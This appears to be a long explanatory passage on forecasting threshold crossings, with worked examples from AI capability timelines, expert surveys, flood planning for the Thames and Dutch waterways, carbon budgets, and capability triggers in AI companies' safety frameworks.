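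Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement in ability would have made the horizon seem to surge as systems passed through the flat stretch. Current systems are well past it, so recent doublings are easier to compare with each other than with earlier ones.

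A doubling time that is robust to measurement error can still change because the underlying trend changes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as an increase from 3.3-fold to tenfold growth a year. A doubling time is of little use without the period it covers, and a forecaster who expects it to change should say so.

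When growth is slow or noisy, the growth rate is safer to report than the doubling time, which is one divided by the rate. On the logarithmic version of the index, the noisy case has a 95% interval of 0.02 to 1.98 doublings a year. That is equivalent to a doubling time of six months to 50 years, and a slightly larger error would leave it with no upper limit. In the steady case, either form works because the interval for the doubling time is only about 0.7 to 2 years.

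### The chance of never crossing

The chance of never crossing is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, but leaving it out can badly mislead readers. In the steady case, it is 0.003% if the trend is straight and the errors are normal. Making the slope's standard error 1.5 times as large raises it to about 0.4%, and giving a 10% weight to a curve that levels off below the threshold raises it to 10%. When the calculated chance is very small, nearly all the real chance comes from possible errors in the model.

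A forecast of "never" is also impossible to check, so a forecaster can instead report the chance of no crossing within a long but finite period. In the noisy case, the chance of no crossing is 5.5% within 50 years, 3.6% within 100 years, and 2.3% ever. The 50-year figure includes cases where the crossing comes later as well as cases where it never comes, but the difference doesn't matter to anyone planning for the next 50 years.

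### How far each input moves the date

Some users will still want a date, and a forecaster can tell them how far it moves when each input changes. For the index, 1 extra point in the gap or the threshold delays the crossing by three months. A slope of 3 instead of 4 delays it by 3.3 years, and a slope of 5 brings it forward by 2 years. With these figures, readers can correct the date themselves if they disagree with an input, and can see which measurement most needs improving.

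The figures hold only near the central estimate. If the slope is really 2 points a year, an extra point in the gap delays the crossing by six months instead of three. In the noisy case, where a slope of 2 is only one standard error from the central estimate, it is better to recalculate the date for a few slopes than to give a single rate of change.

Changing one input at a time can also understate the range when the errors in the inputs are correlated, as they are when the forecaster reads today's level off the fitted line. With the correlation of 0.87 used earlier, a slope of 5 typically goes with a gap of about 36.5 points, and a slope of 3 with a gap of about 43.5 points. The time to crossing then ranges from 7.3 to 14.5 years, instead of 8 to 13.3.

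In March, METR (2026) published a table of this kind for its time horizons, listing each source of uncertainty and the size of its effect. Under the choice of tasks, METR explains that only about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, so the mix of tasks at any one length can strongly affect the estimate, often by a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so it moves a crossing date by one doubling time.

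### Asking for a year or for a probability

Many published dates come from surveys, where the wording of the question has a large effect. The first section described how the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away for researchers who named years, and 34 for those who named probabilities. The raw answers to that 2023 survey are in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. These are the medians:

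| Researchers who named years | Researchers who named probabilities |
|---|---|
| 10% chance within 5 years | 10% chance within 10 years |
| 50% chance within 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years |
| 90% chance within 50 years | 50% chance within 40 years |

The second group's wait is twice as long at both 10% and 50%. The pattern also appears for particular jobs. The median researcher asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople. Only about 15% of the researchers who had to name the year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or later.

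How the threshold was described mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two events should come close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. They note that only the first group was told to assume science would continue without major disruption, and that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have changed how they thought about the question.

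Grace and colleagues calculate their combined dates by giving equal weight to answers from people who named years and people who named probabilities. A reporter can improve on quoting the combined year by publishing the answers to each wording separately and comparing surveys only where the wording is the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. This shift, widely seen as a major change in opinion, is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two wordings within a single survey.

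A common error can affect both wordings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters tend to put general AI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The latest published wave of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from 2024 and again found that researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before.

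### Combining the answers

Probabilities are easier to average than dates because they can't exceed 100%. Among researchers who were asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated, the median answer was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Researchers who were asked instead for the probability within the next 50 years gave a mean of 25% and a median of 10%.

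Even so, the analyst has to choose how to combine them. If one expert says 1% and another 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, though that expert now thinks the event ten times less likely. The analyst can instead convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. This method gives more weight to extreme answers, which is only wise if the people who give them have good reasons.

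Adamczewski shows how much the dates depend on how survey answers are combined. The original analysis of the task question gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. Combining the task and occupation questions from the same survey, and using medians instead of means, changes those dates to 2048, 2073 and 2103, which moves the 50% date by 26 years. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better way to combine forecasts, and chose it mainly for convenience.

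### Quoting more than one point

His main advice is to quote two points of the distribution and leave out the median year. For the 2023 survey, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. If there is more room, he would add how much the experts disagree. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

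Reporting two points on the distribution shows readers that the forecast is wide and makes it harder to mistake a median for a deadline. It doesn't make the analysis more reliable, since the 20% date also moved by 17 years in his reanalysis. His shortest version, that full automation will most likely become feasible "between 2048 and 2103", omits the probabilities, so readers can't tell that there is a 40% chance of a date outside that range.

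Toby Ord made a broader version of this case in early 2026, arguing that people should have "broad" AI timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree so much, he says, that anyone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong. Individual forecasters' distributions are also wide. At the time, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would match top experts at nearly everything peaked in 2028, and he gave a 27% chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

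Ord thinks most people would hear a median of "four years" as three to five, and would complain when the year passed. He prefers to divide Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms: a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. This form shows officials how likely the event is to happen while they are in charge. It also makes revisions easier to follow. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of such a system before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo had earlier given only 28% for the whole current term, which runs about a year longer. Readers who knew that figure could see that an early arrival had become much more likely, not just that the date "2030" was wrong.

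His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Its median is 2038, and its 80% range is from 3 to 100 years away. To decide whether to write a book, which takes about five years to have an effect, he uses the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years rather than the median. He puts that probability at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

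One reply accepted the wide distribution but argued that most people should still focus on early dates. It gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. It argued that early arrival would be more dangerous and leave less time to prepare, so work aimed at it would achieve more, and most of that work would still be useful if AI came later. If work aimed at the early quarter of the distribution is worth three times as much as other work, it deserves half the effort. Ord also favours extra effort on early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk are neglecting projects that take five years or more to pay off. The dispute is about the value of the work, so a forecaster can serve both sides by publishing the probabilities and letting each side decide how much weight to give early arrival.

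Another reader objected to Ord's threshold. Ord had given three examples of a transformed world: AI could seize power, half of all people could never find work, or the pace of technological progress could double. These could happen years apart, and people might argue for years about whether any of them had happened. Ord answered that a precise threshold can be worse. A forecast for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that only people may legally hold, which has little to do with the danger. Publishing a separate probability for each milestone would meet the objection.

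The discussion also covered how to describe a distribution in ordinary speech. One person suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American colleges already publish their students' test scores as ranges. Another thought three numbers would confuse nearly everyone he knew. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This gives two points on the distribution, as Adamczewski recommends, and readers don't need to know statistics to understand it.

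### Plotting probability over time

Climate reports usually plot the expected temperature or damage against time. In *Telling the boiling frog what he needs to know*, Sharpe argues for plotting the probability of crossing a dangerous threshold instead. A frog in slowly heating water may stay put if told the water will be about 2 °C warmer in five minutes. It is more likely to jump out if told that its chance of boiling to death is 1% in five minutes and 100% in twenty.

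Sharpe would show a risk by fixing an outcome and plotting its probability over time. Sharpe reasons that a risk has three parts: how bad the outcome is, how likely it is, and when it might happen. A simple graph can show only two of them, so the third must be fixed. Any fixed year, such as 2100, or fixed probability is arbitrary, but some outcomes mark a real boundary, such as the collapse of a building, the failure of an insurer, or the sea level that puts an island under water.

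What forecasters choose to report can change how serious a risk looks. Under very high emissions, the chance of more than 7 °C of warming stays low throughout this century and then rises above 50%, so a report that stops at 2100 makes the risk look negligible. Graphs of probability over time were rare when Sharpe counted them. One of the main volumes of the IPCC's fifth assessment had only four figures with such graphs, compared with about 26 with graphs of impact over time. Two of the four clearly used a threshold with a physical meaning.

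The method suits harms that occur abruptly at a threshold, such as a building collapsing. Warming of 1.51 °C is only slightly worse than 1.49 °C, so for the Paris limit a temperature forecast is more informative about the damage. Sharpe counts such agreed limits as "political" thresholds, which may matter only as long as the policy lasts. Thresholds with a physical basis can also be vague, since experts have to judge, for example, how many hours of extreme heat are too many. Many thresholds apply to only one place. For some, nobody can calculate a probability, so Sharpe suggests using words such as "unlikely" and "possible". He found that the hardest step was for people to decide what they most wanted to avoid, before any science was done.

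The probability curve is only as reliable as the model behind it. The Ditlevsens' method for the Atlantic current would give a smooth rising curve even for a system with no tipping point. Separate curves for each model or emissions path show this uncertainty better than one average curve.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

A probability curve makes a forecast for 2050 easier to hold to account, because an evaluator can start scoring it much sooner. At the end of each year, the evaluator knows whether the crossing has happened. For each year so far, the evaluator takes the forecast probability of having crossed by then, subtracts 1 if the crossing had happened or 0 if it hadn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better.

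The squaring rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score for that year is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*.

If the index hasn't crossed after eight years, the steady forecast scores 0.04 and the noisy one 0.15, because the noisy one gave more probability to an early crossing. If the index had crossed in year 7, the steady forecast would score 1.53 and the noisy one 1.11. The evaluator can tell the two forecasts apart well before year 20, even though they have the same median.

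Statisticians call the continuous version a threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. The "threshold" is a cut-off in time, here the present, and later dates get no weight. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology show that evaluators can use similar scores for intervals and for single dates, such as a median or a 90th percentile. One such score for a median replaces any forecast or event date later than today with today's date, then measures the distance between the two. If the event hasn't happened by 2026, a forecast of 2024 has an error of two years so far, and a forecast of 2035 has an error of zero.

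Taggart and colleagues warn that scoring only the events that have already happened can make the worse forecaster look better. Suppose 40 of 100 machine parts fail after 5 years and the other 60 after 15. One forecaster predicts 5 years for every part and another predicts 15. After 10 years, an evaluator who drops the 60 working parts finds that the first forecaster has no error and the second is 10 years off on every part. With the cut-off score, the first forecaster has an error of 0 on the failed parts and 5 on the working ones, an average of 3 years. The second has an error of 5 on the failed parts and 0 on the working ones, an average of 2 years, and is correctly ranked higher.

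Todd tested AI forecasts early by comparing levels at fixed dates and found most of them too slow. Most of the forecasters he compared expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Three of Todd's own five forecasts were within his intervals, and the other two were much too slow.

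Scoring in October biases this comparison in the same way, though less strongly. A year-end forecast can already have proved too low by then, but it can't prove too high until December. Todd's $225 billion revenue forecast, for example, may still turn out too high. The bias can't explain the whole result, because some benchmark scores passed the end-of-2026 forecasts a year early.

An early crossing can also settle a long-range forecast decades before the predicted date. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, his forecast of a 7% chance by December 2027 scores 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score.

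An evaluator can also score a scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo assigned each prediction in *AI 2027* a multiplier, with 1 meaning that events were on schedule. Averages over categories of prediction gave 0.58 to 0.66, while the individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, so the result depended on how they combined the figures. At 0.65, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That calculation assumes the early pace continues, but they expected it to change.

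Scoring also discourages ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. The standard score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which it misses, and lower scores are better. If the event falls inside the interval, a range of 3 to 100 years, like Ord's, scores 97, while a range of 1 to 25 years, roughly Kokotajlo's when Ord wrote, scores 24. If both had forecast the same event, the narrower interval would score better unless the event came more than 32 years away. Forecasters should therefore make their intervals only as wide as the evidence requires.

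An evaluator with many past forecasts can also use them to correct new ones. If events have arrived by a forecaster's 10% date in 30% of cases, that date should carry a probability nearer 30%. Taggart and colleagues make this correction with isotonic regression, which adjusts the forecasts without changing their order, and they can include events that haven't happened yet. The method works for wind speeds and tropical cyclones because there are many past cases. General AI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to build a record on nearer milestones, and success with those may not carry over.

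### A model report

For the noisy index, a short report might read:

- **Threshold:** the underlying trend reaches the stated level. A single high reading doesn't count.
- **Chance of crossing:** 3% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 84% within 20, with a 5.5% chance of no crossing within 50 years.
- **Expected level:** 20 points below the threshold in year 5, give or take 11, and at the threshold in year 10, give or take 20.
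- **Growth:** 4 points a year, give or take 2, measured over the whole record.
- **Sensitivity:** if growth is really 2 points a year, the chance within 20 years is 50%. Each extra point in the gap lowers the chance within 10 years by about 2 percentage points.
- **Main assumption:** growth continues in a straight line. Readers who see a 10% chance that it levels off below the threshold should cut each chance of crossing by a tenth, which makes the 20-year figure 76%.

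## Making decisions without a predicted date

Suppose a town will flood when the index from the earlier sections reaches its threshold. The town has just begun building a permanent barrier, which will take seven years, and must decide whether to buy temporary defences until the barrier is ready. A flood would cost £100 million and the temporary defences cost £10 million. To decide, the town needs to know the chance that the index crosses the threshold within the barrier's seven-year lead time.

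By year 7 the index should have risen 28 of the 40 points, leaving a gap of 12. The standard error of that gap is 8.1 points in the steady case (√(4² + 7²)) and 14.6 points in the noisy one (√(4² + 14²)).

| | Steady case | Noisy case |
|---|---|---|
| Central date | 10 years | 10 years |
| Chance of crossing within 7 years | 7% | 20% |
| Average flood loss without temporary defences | £7 million | £20 million |
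| Cost of temporary defences | £10 million | £10 million |
| Cheaper choice | go without | buy them |

The central date is the same in both cases, but the better decision is different. In general, early action pays when the chance of crossing within the lead time is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents, which here is 10%. (This assumes that the defences prevent the whole loss and that the town cares only about average costs.)

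A small error can still change the decision, but the wrong choice does little harm when the probability is close to the break-even point. If the gap in the steady case is really 38 points, the chance is 11% and the town should buy the defences. Without them, its average loss is about £11 million, compared with the £10 million cost of the defences, so the wrong choice costs the town only about £1 million on average.

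Starting the barrier in a year instead of now would leave the town exposed between years 7 and 8. The chance of a crossing in that year is 12% in the steady case and 11% in the noisy one, so the delay would cost £11–12 million on average if nothing else protects the town. Waiting is justified only if a year's interest on the building cost is higher than that.

The town can also try to shorten the lead time. If it could build the barrier in five years instead of seven, the chance of a crossing before completion would fall from 20% to 3% in the noisy case. Buying the land and getting planning permission in advance may therefore help more than a better forecast.

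Some losses are hard to price. Sharpe points out that regulators often set a maximum tolerable probability instead, such as for a building collapsing in an earthquake or an insurer becoming insolvent. If the town will tolerate at most a 1% chance of flooding, it should buy the temporary defences in both cases.

### Acting at a level

If the town hasn't yet begun the barrier, it can tie the start of construction to the index. The index rises 4 points a year and the barrier takes seven years to build, so the town could start when the index is 28 points below the threshold. An observed level that starts a pre-agreed action is called a trigger. If the index rises more slowly, it reaches the trigger later, and the town spends the money later without having to revise a forecast.

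Dutch water planners developed much of the theory. In *Using adaptation tipping points to prepare for climate change*, Kwadijk, Haasnoot and colleagues (2010) started with the country's existing strategies for flood defence, drinking water and the port of Rotterdam, and asked how much change each could withstand. They defined an adaptation tipping point as the amount of change at which a strategy no longer meets its objectives. They found that climate change and rising seas were more likely to threaten the fresh water supply in the west of the country than to cause flooding there. Policymakers found it useful to hear how long a strategy would last.

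Planners need to monitor whatever their strategy depends on, such as sea level. For example, the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, drains into the Wadden Sea by gravity. The Delta Programme's *What is the situation regarding the rising sea level* states that this will become virtually impossible after 0.65 metres of sea level rise, because the sea will be higher than the lake even at low tide. Engineers can plan around that figure without knowing what year the sea will reach it. But the old strategy fails at that point, so work on pumps that take ten years to build has to start well before then.

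*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a planning method that uses a map, similar to a metro map, on which each line is a possible action. A line ends at the action's "sell-by date", when the action stops meeting the targets, and planners must switch to another line before then. They monitor indicators called signposts and start the next action when a signpost reaches a critical value, called the trigger. Most actions take time to carry out, so planners have to set the trigger ahead of the sell-by date by that lead time.

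The sell-by date only has to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a tipping point that arrives in 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. In their illustration for the IJsselmeer, existing policy would supply enough fresh water for about 30 years, while newer model results suggested about 50 for the same target of one shortage in ten years. They recommend first letting the lake's level vary more and using water more efficiently, steps that are cheap and useful in either case. They also recommend planning rules that preserve the option of raising the lake's level by more than a metre, which they didn't expect the country to need before 2080.

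### The Thames Estuary plan

London has used this approach for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, which opened in the 1980s, protects the city from storm surges, and the Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers its eventual replacement or upgrade, along with some 330 kilometres of walls and embankments. Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain how planners set each decision point:

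1. Find the water level at which London will need a new measure.
2. Estimate how long the measure will take to plan and build.
3. Work back to the level at which planners must decide.

Under one option, for example, engineers would raise smaller defences after 20–30 cm of sea level rise and turn the Barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position after 60–70 cm. Other options cope with rises of up to 4.2 metres, the planners' first worst-case estimate for 2100. The planners later reduced that estimate to 2.7 metres. This would have greatly changed a design based on the worst case alone, but Reeder and Ranger report that it refined the plan without changing its recommendations for near-term decisions.

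The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people and properties at risk. At Southend, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. At these reviews it keeps the planned heights of the defences fixed and changes only the dates by which the defences must reach them.

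Another trigger is how often the Barrier closes. More closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency has set a limit of 50 a year on average. The agency must raise the walls upstream before closures reach this limit, so that the Barrier can stay open on more high tides. Even this figure involves judgement, since *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a technical paper on the same estuary, assumes 70 closures a year.

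The plan still contains dates, because councils and builders need them. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the latest changes:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the Barrier's upgrade or replacement | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working | 2070 | 2070 |

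The agency moved the decision about the Barrier ten years earlier to allow enough time for planning and approval. The date when London needs the new defence stayed at 2070, so the change came from the lead time, not the sea-level forecast. The time allowed for planning the downstream work also rose from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Lead times are estimates too, so even with a perfect forecast, a plan can fail because building takes longer than expected.

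### Warming levels and carbon budgets

Climate scientists often separate what will happen at a given level of warming from when that level will arrive. The IPCC's 2021 report describes the climate at 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 °C of global warming. Extreme heat that used to occur on average once in ten years occurs about four times in ten years at 1.5 °C and between five and six times at 2 °C. The climate section's estimated dates for reaching 2 °C differ by about 11 years, but a city can use the same heat figures with any of them.

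Planning around a warming level works well for heat, which responds quickly to warming. But sea level responds over centuries, so the rise at 2 °C depends on how long the world has been that warm. For slow effects like this, planners need a date or a duration as well as a warming level.

A carbon budget goes a step further and replaces the year with a quantity of emissions. It relies on a nearly linear relationship: each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, almost regardless of when people emit it. The IPCC gives a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. The remaining budget is therefore

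(limit − warming so far − further warming from other causes) ÷ warming per tonne.

A government can use this without predicting the path of emissions. The date appears only if someone divides the budget by yearly emissions.

The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in November 2025 that the budget for 1.5 °C would be 170 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or about four years of emissions at the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes. Another year at that rate leaves roughly 130 billion tonnes at the end of 2026.

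A budget this small is very sensitive to errors in the estimate of warming so far. If that estimate is wrong by 0.1 °C, the budget changes by 0.1 ÷ 0.45 trillion tonnes, or about 220 billion. The true budget could then be 350 billion tonnes, which would last more than eight years, or the world could already have exceeded it by 90 billion. For 2 °C, the project's budget was 1,055 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, so the same error changes it by only about a fifth.

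Published estimates of the remaining carbon budget already differ by a large fraction. Forster and colleagues, whose warming rate appeared in the climate section, put the 1.5 °C budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2025. Subtracting two years of emissions leaves about 46 billion, which is roughly a third of the Global Carbon Project's figure and about 80 billion tonnes below it. A difference of that size would have mattered much less at the start of 2020, when the IPCC's budget was 500 billion tonnes.

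At the central estimate of warming per tonne, each year of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.02 °C, whether the budget for 1.5 °C runs out this year or in 2034. Near the limit, this makes warming per tonne more useful than a predicted date to a government deciding how fast to cut emissions.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI companies use triggers in their safety policies. They name a level of capability, test their models for it, and commit to certain protections once a model reaches it. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two such levels for each kind of risk it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These rules don't depend on a date, so they still apply if a model reaches a level sooner than expected.

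Companies can give themselves time to prepare by first testing for a lower level of capability than the one that concerns them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set below the level at which the pace of progress doubles.

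The doubling threshold shows how hard such a level can be to measure. As the section on AI timelines described, Anthropic and Cotra disagreed in November 2026 about whether the company had already reached it. Unlike a flood planner, who can read a tide gauge, the company and outside experts had to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

Some definitions also build in a delay. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" self-improvement is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Requiring a sustained speedup guards against false alarms, but three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

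### Where triggers fail

A trigger needs a measurement that is still reliable near the threshold. In March 2026, METR reported that its time horizon estimates become more sensitive to the method of analysis as AI systems approach the limits of its tests. At the time, none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced this estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. The same change moved the estimates for most other models by only 5–10%.

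METR also tried counting the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This happened because METR fits one S-shaped curve to all the results. A few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. The set had too few long tasks to hold the far end of the curve in place. With a more flexible curve and some noise added to the task lengths, the fit sometimes never crossed 50%, so it gave no horizon.

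Suppose a company had agreed to add safeguards at a horizon of eight hours. Results on the full set of tasks would have triggered them, but results on the private tasks alone would not have. METR notes that reasonable alternative methods generally stay within its published confidence intervals, which are very wide. A cautious company could therefore act when the upper end of the interval reaches eight hours. It would act earlier than necessary in many cases, and it would still need longer tasks before the next threshold. METR's November update added some, which extends the measurement's range for a while.

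Detection can also come too late. For the town, a five-year average of a noisy index lags two years, or 8 points, behind the trend. To start building when the trend is 28 points below the threshold, the town has to act when the average is 36 points below. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that changes in extremes, such as peak river flows, are especially hard to detect because extremes vary so much naturally. They prefer signposts that change gradually, such as sea level, population and land use. In London, the Environment Agency found that river flows were increasing but couldn't easily tell whether the increase was persistent or due to chance.

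*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) adds that a signal must convince people and reach an institution that can act on it. If officials spend three years disputing a trigger, they lose three years of lead time.

The most basic limit of a trigger is that choosing it requires a forecast of speed. The town got its 28 points by multiplying seven years by 4 points a year. If the index speeds up to 8 points a year once it reaches the trigger, it crosses the threshold in three and a half years, when the barrier is only half built. To be 90% sure of finishing in time, the town should add to the 28 points 1.28 times the standard error of its forecast of the gap seven years later. That puts the trigger 38 points below the threshold in the steady case and 47 in the noisy one. The index is now only 40 points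 below the threshold, so in the noisy case the town should have started already.

London faces the same problem with a much longer lead time. Having the new defence in place will take 30 years from the time it is chosen. The sea would rise 11 cm in that time at 3.6 mm a year, and 30 cm at a centimetre a year. To tie the choice to sea level alone, planners would have to decide which rise to allow for.

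When exponential growth speeds up, a fixed trigger gives less warning. Suppose an AI company needs nine months to prepare its safeguards. When METR's doubling time was 212 days, nine months was 1.3 doublings, so a trigger at about 40% of the dangerous horizon would have been early enough. At 3.6 months per doubling, the same trigger gives less than five months' warning, and the company would need to lower it to about 18% to have nine months.

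Forecasting for a trigger is still easier than predicting a distant date, because the forecast has to cover only the lead time and the forecaster can update it with every reading taken before the trigger is reached. This advantage disappears when the lead time is as long as the wait for the crossing. The planner then has to act on a long-range forecast or accept the risk of being late.

### When to give a date

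Some people can't act on a water level and need a date instead. Councils along the Thames have to fit flood walls into their own building plans, and the Environment Agency has given them until 2030 to prepare strategies for their riversides. Contracts, budgets and evacuations also depend on dates. If many organisations have to finish together, a shared date that changes at each review is easier to work with than a water level that each would have to interpret.

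A date is also the better choice when the trend is steep, the growth rate is well known and the crossing is close. The hospital in the epidemics section, with patients doubling every three days, would fill its beds in about nine days. Forecasters should tell its managers "between day 7 and day 11", because the managers have to arrange staff for particular days and the growth rate has little time to change.

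In both situations, the most useful date is often the latest safe time to start. A forecaster can find it by subtracting the lead time from an early percentile of the crossing date. In the steady case, the 10th percentile is 7.3 years away, so the town must start building the barrier within about four months to be 90% sure of finishing in time. In the noisy case, the 10th percentile is 6 years away, so the latest safe start was a year ago.

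When preparations take a long time, the central date and the early one can call for very different plans. Utrecht University's *Flood risk 10 times higher in many places worldwide within 30 years* reports a projection that rising seas will make an extreme water level at Den Helder, on the Dutch coast, 100 times more frequent by 2116, and possibly as early as 2067. If new defences took 40 years to plan and build, the Dutch could wait until 2076 to start if they planned for the central date, but would have to start in 2027 to be ready for the early one.
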